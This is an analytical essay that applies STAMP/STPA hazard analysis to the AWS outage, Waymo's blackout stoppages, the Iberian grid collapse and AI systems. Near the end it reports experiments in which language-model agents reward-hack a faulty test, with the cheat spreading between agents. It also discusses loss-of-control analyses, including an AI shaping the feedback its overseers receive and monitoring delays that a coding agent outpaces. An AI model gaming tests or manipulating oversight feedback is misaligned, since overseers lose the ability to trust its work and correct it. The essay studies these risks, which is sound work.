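The records were an overlap area between the Enactors. AWS had made each update a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, in case two Enactors updated an address at once. This kept each update consistent but did not keep the updates in the right order. As on the NASA aircraft Leveson describes, redundancy caused the problem. With only one Enactor, there would have been no other to overtake it, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

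#### How the fault spread

Most of the disruption came after the DNS repair. For almost 12 more hours, other automatic controllers operated with missing or outdated information about the processes they controlled.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program to manage its physical servers. The program holds a "lease" on each server, a temporary record that it is in charge, and renews the lease with a check every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had no recovery procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers to clear the queues, and by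 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

The next backlog was in the program that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Some load balancers began using machines whose settings had not arrived, so their health checks alternately failed and passed, and automation repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and put it back. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered another automatic safeguard that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched that safeguard off, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

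AWS had also prepared its customer support site for an outage. The site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-data service if that service failed to respond. But the service sent invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The designers had planned only for missing feedback, whereas an STPA analyst would list missing feedback and wrong feedback as separate scenarios.

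AWS does not report any broken hardware behind the initial fault or explain why Enactor A was so slow. It calls the cause a "latent race condition", a hidden flaw that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. STAMP adds nothing to that part of the account, because AWS had already identified the outdated check, and "race condition" describes what a programmer needs to repair more precisely than STAMP's terms do.

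STAMP is more useful for the later hours, which AWS describes one service at a time. The health checks and Enactor A had the same kind of flaw, since both changed what was in service using information that did not match its current state. A constraint on all such automation might limit how much any controller can remove before something confirms that the removal is right. AWS is adding such a limit to its load balancers, making its network program slow incoming work when the queue gets long, and building tests of the lease recovery. In the meantime, it switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide. It could do this because it owned them all, whereas Signal could not order any of these repairs.

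### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That count alone does not distinguish cars waiting for instructions from cars stuck in traffic. Some of the cars blocked emergency crews and public transport.

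Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes send a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had managed well early on, but by evening the growing number of requests was overloading the remote checks.

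An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 50 remote staff each answer one request a minute. At 40 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach a person. A 50% increase in requests has turned brief pauses at junctions into stops long enough to block the road.

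The overload also affected the city's means of getting the cars moved. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo acknowledged that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed, and said afterwards that the city needed a direct line to the company. Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over, then returned them to depots in waves. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) suggests that it may have acted because of requests from the mayor, while Waymo refers to city officials urging people to stay off the streets.

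#### The control problem

The violated constraint was that a driverless car must not stay where it blocks traffic or emergency vehicles. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for a single car at a dark junction but hazardous when many cars do it at once. The controllers were the cars' software, the remote staff, Waymo's managers and the city's police and emergency officials.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, which suggests that their process models had contained too little about the outage as a whole. Managers' model was also outdated. They had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and the practice had worked in smaller outages. It did not change as the fleet grew, which is a case of asynchronous evolution.

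Waymo's account mentions no link between the length of the queue and the number of cars on the road. With such feedback, managers could have started removing cars as soon as delays grew. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if they handle each car's request for help separately.

The city lacked authority as well as information. Police could direct traffic at junctions, but officials had to ask Waymo to withdraw its fleet.

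The component failures were at the substation and the traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He reached the main conclusion of a STAMP analysis within two days, without using STAMP. The control structure also shows that the same overload weakened both the cars' guidance and the city's hotline, which his phrase leaves out.

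Waymo said that its update would let cars cross dark junctions more decisively. Cars that request a person's confirmation less often should block fewer streets, but they will also cross more junctions without it, so the company has to weigh stoppages against collisions. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo and officials agreed that they relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars, a reliance that better training doesn't reduce.

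#### Later stoppages

According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, this time in congestion after the fireworks in and around San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. Nobody was injured. Because the cause was congestion rather than traffic lights losing power, information about power cuts would not have helped. A fleet-wide constraint, such as requiring each car to have enough charge and a clear way out before it enters a crowded area, would cover more situations than a rule for junctions where the lights are out.

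KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city restricted driverless cars for Fleet Week in October, based on what officials had learned in July. The restrictions gave the city some of the authority it had lacked in December.

Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, even if no one can predict which streets will flood. This matters more as the service expands. By August, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response, according to The Star's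 *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, and experts from two unaffected operators led it.

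#### How a grid controls voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a grid. Too much can damage equipment, so protective devices automatically disconnect generators and transformers when the voltage gets too high.

A grid's voltage depends heavily on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power overall, while a lightly loaded one produces it. The voltage therefore tends to rise when the lines carry less power.

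Conventional power stations in Spain adjusted their reactive power automatically as the voltage changed. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but its staff had to switch them by hand. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power only in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units while generating 100 (invented figures) absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50. The voltage then rises, even if it was already too high. Portugal required wind and solar plants to help control the voltage automatically.

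#### From oscillations to blackout

Half an hour before the blackout, the flow of power began to oscillate. Bialek attributes the first episode, at 12:03, to a malfunction in the controls of a solar plant. The second, at 12:19, was a well-known pattern in which the Iberian grid swings against the grids of eastern Europe. Operators followed a procedure that France and Spain had agreed on, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. This stopped the oscillations, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, because it was low during the oscillations. By 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to connect the rest.

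The times below come from the panel's briefing, except for the early losses, which Enlit World reports from the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Wind and solar generators totalling 208 megawatts (MW) disconnect for unknown reasons |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
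| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The grid's frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines that had carried its output more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants.

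The last automatic defence, load shedding, made this worse. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and load shedding disconnects some customers to restore the balance. It worked as designed, but those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Two measures meant to prevent an accident also conflicted at Überlingen.

During the overvoltage that caused the blackout, the voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times its nominal level for 16 seconds. European rules for classifying incidents count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to a section of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), so this overvoltage did not count as one.

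#### Who was responsible for what

Red Eléctrica scheduled the conventional power stations needed for voltage control and operated the lines and reactors. The stations' owners had to provide reactive power close to a reference level at least 75 per cent of the time. Some did not meet this requirement, which had no financial penalty and did not specify how a station should respond to rapid changes. Owners of wind and solar plants followed the fixed-proportion rule. However, the panel found that many of the generators' protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

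The national regulator, the CNMC, approved the rules. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, says Red Eléctrica had noticed that renewable plants were not required to control voltage and was waiting for approval to change this.

Together, they had to enforce the constraint that the voltage stay below the level at which generators disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below that level. At least the first transformer to disconnect did so while the transmission grid was still within the Spanish limit.

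Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that the company's daily calculations always assumed that generators would comply with their obligations. This part of its process model was wrong. On 28 April it had scheduled only ten conventional stations to control voltage, with few in the south, where much of the solar power was. That number may be enough if the stations respond fully, but not if they respond only partly.

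The operator also had poor feedback from small generators, including rooftop solar panels, and investigators still cannot explain many of the early losses. Six months after the blackout, the investigating panel was still missing information from Spanish companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Earlier on the day of the blackout, two railway transformers disconnected in Zaragoza province while the transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica afterwards called this a possible prelude to what happened later at other substations.

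#### The dispute over fault

Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that it did not fail. It points to at least nine incorrect generator disconnections, when the rules only require a grid to survive the loss of any single element. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen when certain conventional stations absorbed more reactive power.

That is good evidence that the stations' shortfall mattered, but more automatic reactors or a different rule for solar plants might also have prevented the blackout. An operator whose plan depends on compliance needs a way to check for it and the authority to act when it is missing. The stations' owners were still responsible for complying.

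The panel did not assign liability. The CNMC is now considering that question and has opened about fifty cases, including one against Red Eléctrica, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026) reports that the regulator also criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and warned that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring power. Similarly, AWS engineers found no procedure for recovering expired leases.

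Several components did not work as they should have, including the solar plant's controls, some conventional stations and some protective devices. The official investigators looked beyond these components without needing STAMP. Their "root cause tree" also covers manual switching, the fixed-proportion rule and the effects of stopping the oscillations. The tree describes interactions well, although Leveson dislikes the search for root causes. STAMP mainly adds the regulator, which does not appear in the simplified version of the tree. However, the panel separately concluded that the rules must adapt.

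### The three failures compared

| | AWS | Waymo | Iberian grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | Never delete the plan in force | Do not block streets | Keep voltage below the level that disconnects generators |
| Main controllers | Planner, Enactors, engineers | Cars, remote staff, managers, city | Grid operator, generators, regulator |
| Wrong process model | An old plan still registered as the newest | A rule for a small fleet still seemed suitable | Planners assumed that generators would comply |
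| Missing feedback or authority | A check just before writing or deleting | A link from the queue to fleet size; city power to remove cars | Data on small generators; power to require voltage control from renewables |
| Component failure | Software defect, no broken hardware reported | Substation and traffic lights | Solar plant controls, some stations and protection settings |

In each case, many machines responded to the same condition in the same way. EC2's manager tried to renew its leases all at once, Waymo's cars all requested help, and Spanish generators disconnected within seconds of each other. Each response made sense for a single server, car or generator, so an analyst who considers one control action at a time could approve all of them.

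Analysing these known accidents does not show that STPA would have predicted them. The published reports identify the few signals that mattered, so it is easy to draw a control structure around them. An analyst working before the accident would have had to consider thousands of signals. A fair test would keep the analysts ignorant of the failure, as in the fertiliser plant study, and include networks that had not failed, to show how many warnings were false alarms.

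The AWS flaw was probably easier to find in advance than the Waymo flaw. "Applies a plan too late" is an ordinary entry in an STPA table, so an analyst who drew the Enactors as separate controllers might well have found the race. Drawing them as a single controller would have hidden it. An analyst could have listed "remote staff reply too late" for Waymo just as easily, but would also have had to imagine a third of the city losing power and ask how many cars would request help at once.

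Before the blackout in Spain, Red Eléctrica already knew about one of the main weaknesses, which was that renewable plants were not required to control voltage. It had proposed changing the rule. Another hazard analysis might have strengthened its case, but the regulator still had to approve the change.

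## Controllers that learn, update or adapt

STPA examines a control structure as it was when the analyst drew it, but the system may keep changing afterwards. Suppose analysts finish the tables for the truck platoon in March. In April one manufacturer sends out an update that makes its trucks brake slightly later. In May another replaces its hand-written speed control with one learned from driving data, and in June a third make of truck starts joining platoons. Nothing has broken, but the March tables no longer describe the trucks on the road. This is another case of asynchronous evolution, except that a software update can change every truck overnight.

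Software that helps with hazard analysis can change in the same way. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to safety tools built on large language models. It identifies hazards such as governing rules that change between runs and confusion over which model version produced a result. A team could compare two analyses of the same design without knowing that different software had produced them.

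### Process models in a neural network

In a hand-written program for train doors, an engineer can find the variable that stores the train's speed and the line that keeps the doors from opening when that speed is above zero. A neural network has no such line, because it computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that the control logic is spread across the whole network, so an analyst can't easily isolate the part that produces a particular command.

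STAMP's terms still apply to controllers that learn. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat an AI controller's process model as whatever understanding of the controlled process it has acquired in training. But an analyst can't inspect this model separately from the control algorithm. If a truck with a learned controller brakes late in fog, the controller may have misjudged the distance, or judged it correctly and braked too gently. STPA lists these as different loss scenarios because they need different repairs.

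STAMP has always included people, who are also hard to inspect. But an investigator can ask a pilot what he thought the aircraft was doing and check his training records for some idea of what he should have known.

The people who supervise a learning system also need an accurate model of it. Barrett and colleagues list several ways this model can go wrong: the system learns during use, its developers update it, or conditions drift away from those it trained on. These changes can make a supervisor's model outdated even if the supervisor remembers everything they learned about the system.

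### Systems that reconfigure themselves

Some systems change by design. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which adjusts it. In one of their examples, a water heater, the managed system heats the water, and the managing system changes how strongly the heater responds to a temperature error when conditions such as water flow change.

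Inside the managing system, a monitor gathers information, an analyser decides whether a change is needed, a planner chooses one and an executor applies it. All four use a store of knowledge, which Diemert and Weber treat as a shared process model. They add the four components to the control structure as controllers, so the safety analyst looks for unsafe control actions in the adaptation as well as in the heating. They then classify each adaptation by how much engineers can establish about it beforehand.

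| Type | What the managing system does | What the analyst has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | Its monitoring might still slow down a safety function |
| I | Chooses from options that are safe in all conditions | It might apply an option outside the approved set |
| II | Chooses from options that are safe only in stated conditions | It might rely on old or wrong information about the conditions |
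| III | Creates or assesses options while running | Its goals might conflict, or its fail-safe response might come too late |

The water heater is Type II. In one unsafe control action, the monitor records a change in flow late, so the analyser works with old data and the water may overheat. Amazon's Enactor A had much the same flaw, because its information was out of date by the time it acted.

Diemert and Weber identified 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios for the heater. They found 45 and 60 for an underwater vehicle and 29 and 33 for a wireless sensor network, both Type III systems. These counts show that analysts can use the method, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA. Diemert and Weber did not compare the two, and they did all three analyses themselves.

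The classification is probably more useful than the counts. Engineers can examine every option before a Type I or II system goes into use, but with Type III they can examine only the mechanism that will evaluate the options. The distinction also helps with systems whose membership changes. A platoon that accepts only truck combinations that engineers have tested, in stated weather, is roughly Type II. One that accepts any truck and calculates a safe gap on the spot is Type III, and its safety depends on that calculation.

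### Testing a learned controller

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Senczyszyn and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At that setting, a penalty of 100 points that lies 50 steps ahead counts as about 60.5 points now. Standard training therefore treats a safety constraint as a cost, which the agent may accept if the reward for breaking it is large enough.

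RL-STPA keeps the first step of STPA and changes the others. Analysts cannot break the network into parts to draw, so they divide its mission into phases, such as takeoff, obstacle avoidance and landing. They then look for unsafe control actions in each phase as a whole, such as avoiding an obstacle too late. To find loss scenarios, they simulate the phase many times, varying the wind, sensor noise and delays, and note which conditions coincide with failure. They use the results to limit where the system may operate or to change its training, then repeat the analysis.

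Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained the drone for 20 million steps and then tested it flying around a tree. It succeeded in every flight in calm air and in wind of 2.25 m/s. The success rate was 95 per cent at 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s. The drone succeeded in 90 per cent of flights around a cluster of three trees with no wind.

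They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. Their results don't support this. Even in calm air with one tree, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree on flights that counted as successes, so it broke its safety constraint in the conditions they approved. The calm-air result also comes from only 20 flights. A drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 flights without a failure.

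The loss scenarios are also thin. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance that was too weak or too strong, which describes the unsafe action without explaining it. They acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes. They then added wind to the training, along with a penalty for flying too close, but do not report whether the retrained drone did better. The method did produce a wind limit that an operator can check before each flight.

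### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a sign, visible before an accident, that risk is increasing. Companies have long used general indicators, such as overdue maintenance or the number of small leaks. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that decades of work on general indicators have brought little progress, and proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind each system's safety analysis. A presentation from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) breaks the work into four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and the assumptions they rest on, develop indicators, and plan what to do when an indicator changes.

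For the drone, one assumption is that the wind stays below 4.5 m/s. The indicators could be the measured wind and the number of flights that pass within half a metre of a tree, and the planned response could be to keep the drones on the ground. For Waymo, a useful indicator would have been the number of requests per remote worker during small outages, tracked as the fleet grew.

Probabilities can serve as assumptions too. Leveson reports that Boeing assumed one battery event per 10 million flight hours on its 787 airliner, but that two occurred in the first 52,000 hours. That is about 385 times the assumed rate. Although two events can't establish the true rate, they show that something in the original analysis was wrong.

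An indicator helps only if someone acts on it. An audit at Bhopal had reported most of the dangerous practices two years before the release, but the company never made sure the plant corrected them. When managers there switched off the refrigeration, they also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, which removed the early warning.

Indicators of this kind suit gradual drift, as at Bhopal, but software that learns or is updated can change too suddenly for a trend to appear. One update can change overnight how a whole fleet brakes. It is therefore safer to treat the update itself as the warning and reopen the analysis before release. Indicators also cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and few engineers could list everything they assume about a neural network.

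### Safety-II and Safety-III

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", which tries to make as many things as possible go right. In the passages of his 2014 book that Leveson quotes, he argues that people keep systems safe by adjusting their work to conditions and catching trouble early. This variation in performance produces good outcomes as well as bad ones, so suppressing it would also suppress the good ones. In his view, investigators should therefore study how work normally succeeds. If he is right, a method that consists mainly of deriving constraints could remove some of the flexibility that prevents accidents.

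Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her 2026 paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, sets out her alternative in more detail. She has three main objections to Hollnagel.

She finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. When a hospital raises its profits by cutting staff, its finances are going right, but it has probably become less safe.

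She also thinks past success is poor evidence that a system is safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. Those earlier treatments showed only that the machine was safe under the conditions in which hospitals had used it.

Leveson's best argument is that people can adapt only if the design lets them. They need to know that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement and left them without working instruments. Leveson defines resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unplanned happens.

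She is less convincing when she writes that she cannot imagine why investigators would study how things usually go right, because one of her own cases gives a reason. A nurse did not give a patient a necessary drug before a new type of operation. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. Nobody told the nurse that the new operation was different, and everyone involved thought somebody else was giving the drug. Explaining the omission requires knowing how the work normally went, which Hollnagel asks investigators to find out.

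The two are closer on the main question than their labels suggest, since Leveson also wants people to be free to vary their performance within safe limits. Her position is stronger for machines that learn. A nurse who adapts usually has the patient's welfare in mind, while a reinforcement learner adapts toward whatever its designers chose to reward. Nor could anyone have predicted from the drone's perfect record in light wind how it would fly at 9 m/s.

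### Checking constraints while the system runs

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) accepts most of STAMP but argues that STPA depends on engineers finding the hazards and constraints at design time. He thinks this no longer works when AI components change their behaviour and separate controllers form different views of the situation. The number of possible states also grows too fast for anyone to examine them all. Just 20 true-or-false conditions give more than a million states.

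Harel proposes that engineers define a limited number of scenarios, each with its permitted states and transitions, and that the system keep a shared record of which scenario is active. The system continually checks that all its parts are in a mode that suits that scenario. If any are not, it suspends normal operation until all of them are. If it cannot determine which scenario applies, it permits only conservative actions.

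His main example is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2001. Someone changed the battery in a GPS unit, which reset it and replaced the target's stored coordinates with the unit's own. The device worked as designed, but its mode no longer matched what its users were doing. A runtime check could have blocked the position until someone confirmed it.

Leveson could reply that she already asks for this, since *Safety-III* includes oversight during operation to ensure that the design's assumptions still hold. But that oversight is mostly done by people, through audits and reports that may take months. Harel wants the machines to do it in time to stop the next command. Preventing some hazards, including the race between Amazon's Enactors, requires that speed.

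Even with runtime checking, designers still have to choose the scenarios in advance and find a safe mode for each. When many of Waymo's cars stopped at once to ask for help, doing so no longer seemed a safe mode. Harel also acknowledges that his additions make a system more complex and tie its parts more closely together. The shared record could become a common cause of failure, because if it held the wrong scenario, every part would act on the same mistake.

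### Cheating among AI agents

Agents built on language models, which plan, use tools and act with little human direction, can change one another's behaviour without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 such agents, each with its design and predictions fixed beforehand. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

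Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

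| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That comparison alone is fairly weak evidence of copying, because agents also cheated more after seeing honest neighbours fail. The experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label are stronger evidence.

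In STAMP's terms, the ban on getting around tests was a constraint on every agent, and the automatic check was a controller with a wrong process model, which equated passing the tests with good work. Its "accepted" label then reached the other agents as feedback. Vaid found some sign of the label's effect inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe scored from 0 to 1 how closely the model's internal activity resembled its state after being told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 when the model had seen a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label. A network's process model is therefore not completely hidden, although this probe falls far short of reading it.

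#### Whether single tests could have shown it

The usual test, which gives one agent one problem, would have shown a cheating rate of 7 per cent and given little cause for alarm. But in a team of 16 agents that each have an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is about 69 per cent, and the others may then copy it.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misalignment. The usual test does miss it, but a tester can also give a single agent a prepared record of other agents' work. Several of the experiments did this and produced some of the clearest results. Adding one sentence to the instructions was also enough to change a lone agent's behaviour. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing any teammate's work.

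A tester can therefore measure how easily one agent copies a cheat, but must choose the right record to show it. The tester needs a network of agents to measure how far a cheat spreads or whether warnings stop it. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30 per cent of the network was cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Timing mattered a great deal in the smaller teams, where 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat after a warning, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

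Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so whether cheating spreads depends on the model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

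### STAMP and loss of control over AI

Barrett and colleagues use STAMP to organise the ways people might lose control of an AI system. They model a single loop, in which a human controller supervises a system that contains an AI, and consider what could go wrong at each point. The controller may underestimate what the AI can do or be too slow to respond to it. An organisation may depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, even when they know they should.

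An AI may have its own model of the person controlling it and may shape the feedback that person receives, a possibility that hardly arises in a chemical plant. STPA normally treats wrong feedback as the result of a fault or a poor design, so an analyst would have to add this case deliberately. Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many of the entries applied. They offer the list as a set of prompts and leave open whether it would work for much more capable AI. They also report that Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a company's use of an AI coding agent and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

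*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. It applies three methods to a generic company based on public documents.

The first, an early-design method related to STPA, looks for gaps in a written plan. It found about 50. For example, the published material named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. This gap may exist only in the documents, since the company might have such a person and not mention it.

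STPA drew attention to commands that arrive too late. A correct command to stop the agent can arrive after the harm if the warning waits in a queue or approval is slow. If monitoring takes 30 minutes and the agent makes one change a minute (a rate invented for illustration), it will have made 30 changes before anyone hears about the first.

The third method was Hollnagel's own Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to examine how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause problems. It suggested that several safeguards could weaken together. Under pressure to work faster, staff might grant more exceptions, drop alerts that never seem to reveal a problem and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable, but they all reduce safety at once, so the safeguards are no longer independent. FRAM also showed that safety can decline suddenly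 as well as drift slowly, because monitoring tuned to an old model may be wrong as soon as the company installs a new one. These are good results for a Safety-II method, and they suggest that analysts should use FRAM alongside STPA.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company and did not confirm that any of these problems occurs. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They recommend that companies track leading indicators such as the delay between an alert and a response, the volume of AI-written code per reviewer and the age of each exception.

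Both studies centre on one AI agent and the people around it, and Barrett and colleagues explicitly exclude systems with several agents. A loop in the FRAM analysis is the closest either study comes to the copying that Vaid observed. The agent's code enters the company's software, which the agent later reads as a guide to its next task, so any bias in its work can become part of the standard for judging later work. Vaid lists code repositories among the channels through which one violation could reach every agent. An analyst who added to the diagram a second agent that reads the same software would have reason to ask what happens when the first agent's cheat passes the checks.

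## Governing networks of autonomous systems

A hazard analysis improves safety only if someone acts on it. Inside one company, a manager is usually responsible for this. When the machines in a network belong to different firms, the responsibility may fall to a regulator, a standards body, an insurer or nobody. STAMP treats all of these organizations as controllers, so an analyst can look for the same flaws in a government agency as in a computer that controls a door.

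### Regulators, insurers and managers as controllers

In her 2026 paper, Leveson adds the ordinary management principles of responsibility, authority and accountability to the control loop. In a safety analysis, a controller's responsibility is a constraint it must enforce. Its authority is the set of control actions it can take. Its accountability depends at least partly on feedback about whether it has done its job.

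People responsible for safety can lack authority or useful feedback. A fire chief who must keep the streets open for fire engines may have no authority to order a stalled robotaxi to move. An agency may be able to suspend a robotaxi firm's permit but learn about blocked streets only weeks later. At Shell Moerdijk, the inspectors' feedback was mostly about paperwork.

Regulators can write rules, issue permits and impose fines. Standards bodies can publish a common message format, but firms usually choose whether to adopt it. Insurers can raise a firm's premium or refuse to cover it, which may work faster than a new law. But insurers respond mainly to claims, and a taxi that delays an ambulance may never lead to a claim.

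The people these controllers act on also adapt to them. *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (Powell, Leveson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a health insurer that rewards hospitals for having few incidents of a certain kind. Hospital managers pass the incentive on to their staff, who may simply report fewer incidents. The insurer then believes that patients are safer when they are not. A car insurer that offered robotaxi firms a discount for few reported stoppages could make the same mistake.

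A regulator can take unsafe control actions too. Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas (2025) studied the Sikorsky S-92A, a helicopter that lacks certification for landing on raised decks at sea but works mostly offshore under exemptions from the FAA. According to MIT, they applied CAST to a hypothetical accident based closely on a real incident. They found unsafe decisions by the crew, the operator, the manufacturer and the FAA.

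### Robotaxi firms sharing one city

The table sketches the control structure for an American city where several firms run robotaxis. Details vary from place to place.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
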